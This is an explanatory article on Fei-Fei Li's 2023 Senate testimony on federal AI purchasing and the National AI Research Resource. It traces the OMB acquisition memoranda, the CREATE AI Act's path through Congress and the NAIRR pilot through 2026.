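# Fei-Fei Li's 2023 Senate testimony on AI procurement and public AI research

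## The hearing and Li's argument

On September 14, 2023, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li testified before the US Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs at *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement*, a hearing on how federal agencies buy artificial intelligence. She asked that agencies buy AI responsibly, that Congress create a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to give researchers and educators shared computing power, data, models and training, and that the government invest far more in public AI research.

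Li is a Stanford professor best known for ImageNet, a very large set of labeled photographs that researchers used to train and compare programs that recognize objects. ImageNet contributed to the rise of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. Li directed Stanford's AI Lab for five years, and during that period she also worked at Google as a vice president and as chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud. By 2023 she was co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which she had helped found. In a footnote to her written testimony, *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (Li, 2023), she stated that she spoke only for herself. The disclaimer matters somewhat because HAI had already designed a course for federal employees, which Li praised to the senators.

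Four other people testified: Rayid Ghani, who teaches machine learning and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University; Devaki Raj, co-founder of CrowdAI, a startup that sold image-analysis tools to the government; William Roberts, who had run purchasing for the Defense Department's Joint AI Center; and the journalist Michael Shellenberger.

### Why purchasing mattered

Procurement, or acquisition, is the process by which government agencies choose, contract for and buy goods and services. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, divides the process into three phases. Before the award, an agency defines what it needs and invites offers. At the award, it compares the offers and picks a vendor, and afterwards it monitors the vendor's performance. Monitoring matters more for AI than for goods such as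 office furniture because an AI system can change, or become less reliable, after delivery.

The hearing was the third on AI that the committee's chairman, Michigan Democrat Gary Peters, had convened in 2023. The first, in March, covered AI's promise and risks, and the second, in May, covered its use in government. In *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery*, Peters (2023) said the committee was turning to purchasing because agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. Private industry had not yet settled on standard ways to evaluate AI for risk, and Peters thought the government's purchasing terms could shape those standards for everyone.

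Peters gave no source for "over half", and the figure appears to conflict with a study Li cited. *AI's Promise and Peril for the U.S. Government* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) summarized a survey of 142 federal agencies in which the agencies' own technologists had produced 53% of the AI uses profiled. Later counts are more consistent with Peters's claim. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), contractors were involved in developing about 63% of the 2025 uses for which agencies reported the developer, and 72% of those in full operation. Agencies did not report the developer for most entries in the inventory, so both percentages are rough.

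### The argument, step by step

Li began with the benefits of AI, most of them in health care, where she has done much of her research. Algorithms can spot anomalies in X-rays and MRI scans. They can also take over some of doctors' and nurses' paperwork, and lower the cost of Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs, by preventing emergencies and repeat hospital stays. The Department of Health and Human Services was already testing AI models to detect fraud in a system that handles more than a million transactions a day.

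Li then discussed the harms of AI. Credit-scoring tools are less accurate for low-income members of minority groups, whose credit histories contain less data. Health data raises privacy problems. She also warned that a technology for preventing hospital infections could one day be used for surveillance.

Li then turned to the government's power as a customer, writing that responsible buying could shape the field "in a more immediate and direct way than any future regulation". An agency can put a condition into its next contract without waiting for Congress to pass a law. A few months later, in Nextgov/FCW's *Improving government capacity is key for AI deployment, experts tell Congress* (2024), Peters likewise called procurement a "very effective way" to think about regulating AI. Roberts pointed out at the hearing that this power has a limit, because the companies the government most wants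 may decline to sell if the terms are too restrictive.

Li connected procurement to research, since buying AI well takes people who understand it. Training the most advanced models takes vast amounts of data and compute (the processing power needed to train and run AI models), which only a few companies can afford. Universities and government laboratories therefore play little part in frontier work. Li argued that without public investment the country could not train enough people to write sensible rules or to "ensure ethical AI procurement".

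Her remedy was the CREATE AI Act, a bill introduced that summer to establish the NAIRR. It was an authorization bill, the kind that creates a program or permits spending on it. Congress provides the money separately, through an appropriation, and a program can be authorized for years without being funded.

Li's spoken and written statements differed in what they asked for. Before the senators, she made evaluation a central requirement. Drawing on her experience with ImageNet, she said that buyers should judge a model on its accuracy, fairness and reliability under real-world conditions. The written statement mentions evaluation only as one of several things vendors should disclose, namely how they would make it possible to check their models against federal standards. It also asks for national laboratories to work on the hardest problems and compares procurement with regulation, both of which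 she left out when she spoke. *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2024), the committee's printed record of the hearing, contains the spoken version.

### What the other witnesses wanted

The three other witnesses who dealt with procurement asked for more practical things. Ghani (2023), in *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement*, wanted agencies to buy for a specific use rather than buy "AI", to use common contract templates, and to consult the people a system would affect. Raj, in *Written Testimony of Devaki Raj*, asked agencies to prepare their own data for vendors, write retraining into contracts, and test products before and after purchase. She also wanted small firms to have a clear path from a pilot project to a lasting program. Roberts, in *Written Testimony of Will Roberts*, asked for more flexible types of contract for civilian agencies and, above all,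 mandatory AI training for everyone who buys for the government. All three wanted better-trained buyers, as Li did, but none made a large research program a condition of good buying.

### Could agencies buy well without the research program?

Roberts came close to contradicting Li outright. He wrote of AI that "the Government does not make it. It buys it," and argued that government spending on talent should therefore go mainly to acquisition teams rather than technical experts.

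Much depends on who the "trained people" are. A contracting officer has to know what to ask a vendor and which rights to secure, and a short course can teach much of this. Stanford HAI's *AI Training for U.S. General Services Administration* (2022) describes one held a year before the hearing, for the agency that handles much of the government's common purchasing. It had five online sessions and required no technical knowledge. By the autumn of 2024 the program had grown to 21 sessions, including a track on acquisition, and GSA's *Empowering responsible AI* (2024) reports more than 14,000 registrations from nearly 200 government organizations. HAI, Princeton and George Washington University's law school taught the sessions. The registrations show that the government could reach buyers on a large scale without first building a national research resource, though they don't prove that contracts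 improved.

Specialists who can examine how a model works are harder to find. GAO interviewed officials at five agencies for its 2026 report, and all five said limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers was an obstacle to buying AI. Officials working on a system to help decide veterans' benefit claims said they had struggled even to set the criteria for comparing vendors. So Li was right that agencies lacked people, and two more years of courses had not solved the problem.

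It is more doubtful that public research would supply those people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that about 2% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada take government jobs, up from 0.7% in 2021, while well over half still go to industry. Brookings attributed the shortage to slow hiring, lower pay than in the private sector and limited prospects of promotion, and added that the workforce cuts of 2025 may have driven out newly recruited specialists. A larger supply of graduates would help somewhat, but if pay and hiring stayed the same, most of them would presumably still go to industry.

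Li's last step has better support in a point about evaluation that she stressed only when she spoke. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet because the systems vary so much. As an example of the difficulty, Raj had told the senators about a model that CrowdAI built to find the remote airstrips drug traffickers use in South America. It found every airstrip but also flagged so many dirt roads that analysts could make little use of the results. Training in contract law would not have revealed that flaw, because finding it took a test that matched the task. Devising such tests is research, and vendors have little reason to pay for it when the results may embarrass them. Agencies could buy considerably better than they did in 2023 without a large public research program, but they would still have trouble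 checking vendors' claims. That supports public work on evaluation more than the "moonshot" that Li had in mind.

### What "responsible" means

Several senators tried to find out what a responsible purchase would look like in practice. Peters asked Li how agencies should judge AI systems, given that trust seemed to require more than an understanding of the mathematics. Li answered with three everyday cases. An equation explains why a dropped bottle falls. Few people who take Tylenol could explain how it works, but they trust it because they know the government regulates drugs. A map application offers a third kind of explanation by showing users their choices, such as the fastest route or the one without tolls. The kind of explanation a buyer should demand therefore depends on the use. The distinction is helpful, but the Tylenol case assumes a regulator that examines the product before anyone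 can buy it, which AI lacked in 2023.

Maggie Hassan, Democrat of New Hampshire, asked what federal purchasing policy should consider to keep AI safe. Li replied that machines have no values apart from human ones. She said buyers should look for problems of privacy, bias and trustworthiness at every stage, from data collection to inference (running the finished model), but she did not name a test that a product would have to pass.

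Richard Blumenthal, Democrat of Connecticut, described insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, that used AI in deciding what care to cover. He asked the witnesses whether the law should require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI or when AI helps decide their case. Li, who had spent long hours on the phone over denied claims for her parents, supported disclosure as part of a wider approach. No witness objected, but Ghani thought disclosure was not enough by itself. He thought people also needed a way to contest the decision, as they have when a bank must tell them why it refused a loan.

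James Lankford, Republican of Oklahoma, asked for a concise definition of the responsible use of AI. At first nobody spoke. Raj then suggested that everyone should benefit equally from a system. Li said that no single definition would fit, because a responsible drug differs from a responsible financial product. She suggested starting from constitutional values and working out what they require in each use. Lankford asked who would do this, and Li proposed that regulators, industry, consumers and the public sector do it together, with the Food and Drug Administration playing a large part in health care.

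Lankford was not satisfied, and he had a point, because "it depends on the use" doesn't give a contracting officer a requirement to write into a contract. Later in the hearing, Ghani supplied much of what was missing. He estimated that agencies could standardize about 80% of their requirements, which are the questions they ask every vendor about how it built and tested its system and for whom the system fails. The people responsible for each program would have to supply the remaining 20%, including the choice between saving money and improving a service. By that division, Li's answer holds for value judgments like this one, but not for most of the requirements.

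### Paul's objection

Rand Paul of Kentucky, the committee's senior Republican, doubted that any of this would restrain the government. A federal appeals court had just found that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by pressing social media companies to remove posts, and Paul feared that AI would let them police speech far more efficiently. He said that no Senate Democrat, to his knowledge, had criticized the meetings at which the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security discussed such posts with the companies. He asked how contracts and transparency could solve the problem "if we cannot even agree on what the First Amendment is". He added that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had refused him even unclassified documents, and that Congress could hardly supervise the agency's contracts if it could not see its budget.

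Shellenberger, whom Paul had introduced, agreed with him, and nobody at the hearing rebutted Paul. Li said in her written testimony that she shared Paul's concerns about surveillance, and in her reply to Hassan she mentioned constitutional values and the Bill of Rights, "as Senator Paul said". She did not explain how a purchasing rule would protect those values from an agency that meant to override them.

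The objection is sound, because terms of purchase bind the vendor, and an agency that wants to monitor speech can buy a tool that meets every requirement for accuracy and disclosure. But the objection has little bearing on the weather models, fraud detection and benefit claims that took up much of the hearing, where the parties do not dispute the system's purpose. Paul said he did not oppose oversight through contracts but thought it insufficient. In 2024 the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, leaving the free speech dispute unresolved. The committee now lists Paul as its chairman and Peters as the ranking member.

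## What Li asked of government purchasing, and the rules that followed

Li's requests to the government as a buyer took up only a few sentences, but they were fairly precise. In her written statement to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, she wanted vendors to disclose:

- how their AI systems work
- how they designed, collected and annotated their dataset
- what risks their systems pose
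- how they would make it possible to evaluate their models against federal standards

Annotating a dataset means labeling its examples, such as by marking old insurance claims as honest or fraudulent, so that a model can learn the difference. When she spoke, Li added that vendors should explain how they reduce the risks. She also wanted buyers to evaluate systems for accuracy, fairness and reliability under real-world conditions, and she supported training for purchasing officials.

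### The requests applied to a Medicare tool

Suppose the Department of Health and Human Services wants to buy a tool that scores Medicare claims for signs of fraud and holds back payment on the suspicious ones. Under Li's terms, the vendor would explain what the score depends on, such as billing codes and a clinic's past claims, where it got the claims used to train the model, and who labeled them as fraudulent. If the labels came from past investigations, the model has partly learned where investigators chose to look, and it may give high fraud scores to a type of clinic simply because investigators visited such clinics often. The vendor's list of risks should include late payments to honest doctors and leaks of health records.

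A tool can have high overall accuracy and still be wrong about most of the claims it flags. In an invented example, the tool screens a million claims, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. It catches 9,000 of these and wrongly flags 2% of the honest claims. The vendor can truthfully advertise an accuracy of about 98%, but 2% of the 990,000 honest claims is 19,800, so more than two-thirds of the flagged claims are honest. Raj's airstrip model had the same weakness.

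To check fairness, the department would compare false-flag rates across groups. The tool might wrongly flag rural clinics more often because the vendor had few of their claims to train it on. To check reliability, the department would run the tool on recent claims, since fraudsters change their methods. A trained buyer would know to ask how many flags are wrong and to keep the test claims away from the vendor.

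### Training

Congress had already passed a law on AI training when Li testified. The *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act*, or AI Training Act (U.S. Congress, 2022), became law on October 17, 2022. It requires the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management, to provide training at least once a year and update it every two years. The training is for people who manage programs, plan and test systems, award contracts, run logistics or estimate costs. It must cover how AI works, its benefits, its risks (including discrimination and loss of privacy) and ways to reduce them.

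The law leaves out the Defense Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration, and it lapses after ten years. OMB must offer the training, but nobody has to attend. OMB must measure participation and collect feedback, which would show whether people liked the course but not whether they bought better systems afterwards. Roberts told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the law dealt with technical knowledge, but that buyers also needed to understand the AI market and contract questions specific to AI, such as who owns a trained model.

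Li said HAI had tailored its course for the General Services Administration (GSA) to meet the act's requirement. The acquisition track that GSA offered by 2024 partly answered Roberts. The program also continued after the change of administration. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) recommends the yearly training to agencies. OMB memoranda are binding instructions, but this one uses "should" for the training.

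### An AI officer in every agency

Li also praised the AI LEAD Act, one of two bills on AI leadership that Peters had introduced that year. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's account of the hearing, *Congress Discusses How To Govern The Acquisition of AI* (2023), the AI LEAD Act would have given every agency a chief AI officer, and the other bill would have extended AI training to all federal managers.

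Lankford disliked the idea of an AI officer. He said the officer's job would be to increase the use of AI, which would be "like having a screwdriver representative in each agency". He preferred to have AI specialists among an agency's existing technology staff. Li replied that AI was a "horizontal technology", useful in every field, and that understanding it could not be left to one person per agency. Her answer supported training many people more than it supported creating the office.

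The AI LEAD Act had not become law when that Congress ended in January 2025. Agencies had chief AI officers by then anyway, because President Biden had ordered it in October 2023 and OMB had put the order into effect through memorandum M-24-10 on March 28, 2024. The Trump administration replaced that memorandum but kept the position. OMB's M-25-21 gave each agency 60 days from April 3, 2025 to name a chief AI officer. An agency may give the title to someone who already has a similar post, such as its chief information officer, if that person has significant expertise in AI.

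Lankford's worry looks more reasonable now than it did in 2023, because the officers responsible for spreading AI also decide on exceptions to its safeguards. Their first duty under M-25-21 is to "promote AI innovation, adoption, and governance". They can also waive a safeguard for a particular system if they find in writing that the safeguard would raise the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. There are real checks on these waivers. Officers must report each one to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

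### The rules on disclosure and testing

Before Li testified in 2023, Congress had already told OMB, in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, to find a way to bring AI contracts into line with its guidance on AI use. Biden's order of October 2023 gave OMB 180 days after issuing that guidance to do so. OMB issued the guidance, M-24-10, in March 2024 and at the same time asked the public for advice on contracts in *Responsible Procurement of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (OMB, 2024). It finished the contract rules, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (OMB, 2024), or M-24-18, on September 24, the last day allowed. They became public on October 3 with the White House's announcement, *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024).

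M-24-18 came close to Li's list. When an agency bought AI that could affect people's rights or safety, it had to consider asking the vendor for eight kinds of information, including the source and selection of the training data, the system's known limitations, and its real-world performance for different demographic groups. But it had to demand an item only if it needed the information to satisfy a law or policy. Contracts also had to address how vendors managed their data, including labeling.

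Contracts for AI that affected rights or safety had to comply with the memorandum by December 1, 2024. For all other AI, its rules covered only solicitations (invitations to bid) issued from March 23, 2025. OMB rescinded the memorandum eleven days later, on April 3. Its replacement, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, applies to solicitations issued from September 30, 2025. For almost six months, neither set of contract rules covered new solicitations for AI.

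The administration justified the change on grounds of speed. In a statement from the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI, largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The new memoranda nevertheless keep much of the old structure. Both administrations used their memoranda to turn broad principles into procedures. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law-journal article, calls such tools "intermediate instruments". Lankford had found roughly this step missing from the talk of "responsible" AI.

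#### What a vendor must now disclose

OMB's M-25-21 sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI systems, those whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that summarizes the data, describes how it was collected and prepared, and sets out the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. An agency that buys the system will usually need the vendor's help with this, so OMB tells agencies to warn bidders what documentation they will have to supply. A later memorandum, M-26-04, adds some requirements for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

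| Li's request | High-impact AI | Other AI | Extra rule for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the system works | Required in effect | Optional | Agency must request a summary document |
| How the vendor designed and collected the dataset | Required in effect | Optional | Only what the summary happens to cover |
| How the vendor annotated it | Missing, unless "preparation" covers it | Missing | Missing |
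| What risks it poses | Required in effect | Optional | Usually part of the summary |
| How the agency can evaluate it | Required | Required | Vendor's own bias results optional |
| Federal standards to evaluate it against | Missing | Missing | Missing |

"Required in effect" means that the duty falls on the agency, which cannot meet it unless the vendor provides the information.

Of the current rules, those on testing come closest to what Li wanted. Before choosing a vendor, an agency must test the proposed system as far as practicable. The contract must then allow regular evaluation, for example every three or six months. In an independent evaluation, the agency must use data it has chosen itself. This data should resemble the data the system will process in use, and the vendor should not be able to see it. The vendor must provide the access and time needed for the evaluation. An agency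 may let the vendor run the tests instead, but it must then ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

This would help a great deal with the imaginary Medicare tool. OMB presumes that AI used to detect fraud against government services is high-impact when it is a principal basis for a decision, and a tool that stops payments would qualify. The department would have to test it on claims the vendor had never seen, which should expose the false flags. Doctors whose payments it stopped should have access to human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. If the tool only ranked claims for an investigator to read, the department might decide that it was not high-impact, but an official would have to explain that decision in writing to the chief AI officer.

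The current rules cover fairness less well than accuracy and reliability. An impact assessment must still address unlawful discrimination and, where relevant, describe what the data contains about legally protected groups. But neither of the April 2025 memoranda calls for performance figures by demographic group, as M-24-18 did. The department could satisfy the current rules without finding out whether the tool wrongly flags rural clinics twice as often as urban ones. That seems a serious omission, because the overall error rate would not show the difference.

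The rules also have wide exemptions. M-25-22 does not cover the intelligence agencies, AI in national security systems, or common commercial products with some AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text. But the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, both of which worried Paul, have to follow it when they buy other AI.

#### Whether agencies comply

Agencies do most of the checking themselves. They had until about the end of September 2025 to publish plans for complying with OMB's M-25-21, and until April 3, 2026 to document the required safeguards for their high-impact systems. If a system doesn't meet the requirements and has no waiver, the agency must stop using it. An independent reviewer must examine each impact assessment, but the reviewer works for the same agency and only needs to have had no part in developing the system.

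A published plan is weak evidence of what the contracts contain. The outside evidence is indirect and not very encouraging. Brookings found that agencies left the developer's name out of most entries in their 2025 inventories, and that is simpler to report than how the data was labeled. The officials who told GAO that they lacked technical experts would presumably struggle to design the tests that M-25-22 requires.

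Memoranda are also easy to replace, as April 2025 showed. Peters had tried to put similar duties into law with the PREPARED for AI Act, which he and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced in June 2024. It would have required agencies to assess the risks of AI before buying or using it, and to write safeguards into their contracts. The bill did not become law before that Congress ended. In July 2026, the OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026) still listed M-25-22 as the memorandum for federal AI purchasing.

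### Does purchasing set norms?

Li argued more broadly that the government could shape the whole field through what it bought. The Trump administration, whose aims were rather different, attempted this directly with the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on July 23, 2025. The order sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit when the evidence is uncertain. "Ideological neutrality" means that it should not slant its answers toward a doctrine, and that developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

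On December 11, 2025, OMB turned the order into contract terms in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025). Every new solicitation for a language model must include terms on the two principles. Agencies must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report bad answers, and at least one "card", a document that summarizes a model, system or dataset. They should make these terms material to payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. OMB advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

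Under the memorandum, an agency *may* ask for the results of a vendor's bias tests, for example from pairs of matching prompts on political topics, if it thinks the planned use calls for them. On the same condition, it may ask about the hidden instructions that steer a model's answers and about changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign government's rules. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* overstated this by presenting the memorandum as an order to measure and disclose political bias.

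OMB's director, Russell Vought, presented the policy as a way to increase trust in AI. That argument has some merit, since an official who asks a model about a law or a historical event needs an accurate answer, whatever the developer's politics. Merve Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objected that the policy lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies too little scrutiny to existing contracts. The text mostly supports her, since vendors supply the required documents and agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", at the latest before they extend them. The testing rules in M-25-22 also apply to language models, so agencies can run their own checks, but OMB has not said what result would count as neutral.

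The episode supports Li's point about speed. Less than five months after the order, its principles were a condition of selling language models to the government, although Congress had passed nothing. The requirements may not have changed the models much, since large developers already write use policies and model cards, which mostly satisfy the minimum. The memorandum also expires after two years unless OMB extends it, and another administration could remove the requirements as quickly as this one imposed them. Companies therefore have reason to wait before rebuilding a product around them.

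Truth-seeking overlaps with the accuracy and reliability that Li asked for, and she would presumably welcome the model cards. Her concern with bias was different, because she had in mind systems that work less well for some groups, such as the credit-scoring tools in her testimony. Testers can count those errors, but whether an answer about immigration is neutral depends much more on who is judging. Here the government judges, and it can cancel the contract.

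In early 2026 the Pentagon also used its position as a buyer to press Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to allow any lawful military use of them. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, the Pentagon moved to label it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A contract clause that GSA drafted in March 2026 would similarly require vendors to license their AI for any lawful government purpose.

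In this case the buyer, the Pentagon, was trying to remove safeguards that the seller, Anthropic, had put in place. The Pentagon argued that the law should decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not have a veto over its operations. That is a serious argument, since Anthropic is not an elected body. The company's defenders answered that "any lawful use" permits too much, because the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible, especially in surveillance. Anthropic did not give way immediately when it lost the government's business.

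Li told the senators that agencies should examine vendors closely "to ensure their goals align with those of the federal government". She evidently assumed that the government would be more careful than its vendors. She did not discuss what should happen when a vendor's standards are stricter than the government's, and the Pentagon could have quoted the same sentence against Anthropic.

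## The National AI Research Resource, from proposal to operations center

The NAIRR was the most developed of Li's three requests. A federal task force that included Li had published a detailed plan for it eight months before the hearing.

### What the NAIRR would supply

The NAIRR Task Force's plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), describes a service that would mostly connect researchers to computers run by supercomputer centers, cloud companies and other providers. The NAIRR would add datasets, software, training and testbeds (controlled settings for trying out AI systems), and make everything available through a single website. Its users would be researchers and students at American universities, nonprofits, startups and small businesses.

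Suppose a biologist at a small college wants to train a model to spot diseased cells in microscope images. The college has no suitable processors, and renting them would use up the biologist's grant. Under the plan, the biologist would apply through the website and, if accepted, get time on a provider's machines and help from support staff. Ordinary projects would run in an open zone, and projects using legally protected data, such as patients' records, would run in a secure zone with stricter controls.

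The task force wanted the NAIRR to serve many small projects like this one, as well as some that train very large models. One federal agency would house it, a committee of agencies would set its direction, and an independent "operating entity" would run it day to day.

The task force put the cost at $2.6 billion over the first six years, or about $433 million a year. Of that, $2.25 billion would pay for the computing, data and other resources. To keep them up to date, the government would invest $750 million every two years in resources meant to last six years. The operating entity would need a further $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation $5 million.

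### Where the idea came from

In 2020 Li and John Etchemendy, then co-directors of HAI, called for a "national research cloud" that would give universities computing power and access to government data. Stanford University's *Legislation bolsters public AI research efforts* (2023) says HAI had supported such a resource "for years".

Congress took up the idea in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, passed as part of the annual defense bill. The act required the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research, to set up a task force with the White House science office. The White House's *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021) lists Li among the twelve members. Stanford HAI announced her appointment the same day in *HAI Co-Director Fei-Fei Li named to National Artificial Intelligence Research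 Resource* (2021).

So Li was asking Congress to adopt a plan that she had helped write and that might benefit Stanford's researchers. Her membership was public, but she did not mention it in her written testimony.

### Li's case for the CREATE AI Act

The task force had attached draft legislation to its report, and in July 2023 members of both chambers introduced the CREATE AI Act. Li told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that she was "unequivocally a strong supporter". She argued that the bill would give academic researchers the computing power and data to innovate and to train the next generation.

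To show how far universities had fallen behind, Li said that only three of the previous year's 32 significant industry breakthroughs had come from academia. That misstates her source, HAI's AI Index, which had counted 32 significant models from industry and another three from academia, though universities were far behind by that count too.

It is less clear that the NAIRR could have corrected it. The task force put private investment in AI at about $93.5 billion for 2021, more than 200 times the NAIRR's proposed yearly budget, and the NAIRR's money would have been spread over many projects. Universities could not have kept up with the leading companies on that budget, but they could have trained smaller models, applied AI in other sciences, and tested companies' systems. The task force listed auditing and evaluation among the fields it hoped to support, and these are also where federal buyers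 most need help.

### Three years in Congress

The 2023 bills got through committee but no further before the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee approved its version in July 2024. Axios (2024) reported that the House Science Committee approved the companion bill on September 11, 2024, along with eight other AI bills. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, Lofgren (2026) recalled that the bill had been "ready for the finish line".

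Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced the CREATE AI Act on March 26, 2025 as H.R. 2385. FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill to codify AI research resource at NSF gets reboot* lists academics, nonprofits and small businesses among those the bill was meant to serve. According to the Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced*, the main change from the earlier bill was a section that let the NAIRR accept donations from companies and federal agencies, which the sponsors said would avoid "a massive new federal expenditure". Donors could give cash, services or property, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

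A Senate version, S. 4441, followed on April 29, 2026. Its sponsors gave different reasons for it in *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026). Young, an Indiana Republican, cited competition with China, while Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, did not want "a small number of large companies" to shape AI research alone. Li had made both arguments in 2023.

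On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for an amended H.R. 2385. The table compares the three recent versions, and its last column follows the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), the replacement text posted three days before the vote. According to the committee, members then added a requirement that the NAIRR's resources work together.

| | House bill, March 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | House substitute, June 2026 |
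|---|---|---|---|
| Must NSF create the NAIRR? | Yes | Yes, within a year | Only if NSF's director finds the pilot successful |
| Who manages it? | A program office at NSF, with an interagency steering group | A program office at NSF, which may delegate tasks | NSF, which may choose an outside operating entity |
| Foreign restrictions | No employees of certain foreign governments | No employees or agents of certain foreign governments | No institutions that operate in a "foreign country of concern" |
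| Fees | Free tier, with extra use at cost | Optional, but with a free tier | Optional, but with a free tier |
| Private contributions | Cash, services or property | In kind | In kind |
| Sum authorized | None | None | None |

The biggest difference, shown in the first row, is that the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would require NSF to act, while the House substitute leaves the decision to NSF's director, with no deadline and no definition of success. NSF already praises the pilot highly, so the success condition might be easy to meet, but a director who wanted to drop the program could presumably do so.

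The House's foreign restriction could also have odd results. The Senate bill excludes individuals who work for certain governments, but the House bill excludes whole institutions that operate in countries such as China. Read literally, the House text might shut out researchers in North Carolina or New York because Duke and New York University have campuses in China.

One provision of the House substitute comes close to Li's argument that good purchasing depends on research. It would require the operating entity to open the NAIRR to federal agencies and Congress so that officials could learn about AI. This would give buyers some practical experience but do little about the pay and hiring problems that keep specialists out of government.

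The House bill did not pass quickly despite a unanimous committee vote. In early September 2026, LegiScan's tracking page, *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), still showed no action after June 25. The Senate bill had made even less progress by June, when AIP's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed only its introduction.

CRA predicted in 2025 that the bill would need to be part of a larger package. In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a discussion draft of such a package, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which has a section on the NAIRR. But the draft would also override many state AI laws, as Roll Call noted in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and that is far more contentious than computing time for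 universities. In July, House members introduced the draft's rules for frontier developers as a separate bill, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). By mid-September, no vote on AI regulation was expected, St. George reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (2026). Congress could also pass the bill as part of the annual defense bill, which is how it created the task force.

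### The pilot

The executive branch moved faster. In an executive order on October 30, 2023, President Biden directed NSF to start a pilot, which it launched in January 2024. He signed the order less than seven weeks after Li testified, but the task force had already suggested a pilot in its January 2023 report, so her testimony may not have influenced the order.

The pilot relies on its partners to contribute computing, data, models and staff expertise rather than money. NSF counted 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners in its 2025 call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The private partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. At the launch, Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits and Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and other support. Researchers and educators access the resources through the pilot's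 website.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the pilot continued, as an NSF spokesman confirmed to FedScoop that year, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended a "lean and sustainable" operation to carry the NAIRR beyond the pilot. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, but it was still running when NSF announced the new operation that September.

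NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run the NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin, under a five-year, $35 million award. The operations center will build a permanent website, coordinate the providers, train and support users, and gradually take over work from the pilot. NSF will review its performance after two years.

Counts of the pilot's users differ slightly. NSF counted over 800 research projects in its announcement. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), written for the San Diego center, lists about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states. The figures needn't conflict, since an educator who uses the NAIRR for a class may not have a research project.

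The pilot seems to have grown quickly. NSF counted just over 400 teams and educators after the first 18 months, or about 22 a month. If the San Diego figure uses the same definition, it added roughly 500 in the following year, or about 42 a month.

These numbers are weak evidence of how well the pilot meets researchers' needs. A team with a few hundred dollars of cloud credit counts the same as one with weeks on a supercomputer. NSF said the pilot had demonstrated demand, but did not report in its announcement how much computing the projects received or how many applicants it turned away. Without those figures, nobody can tell how large the unmet demand is.

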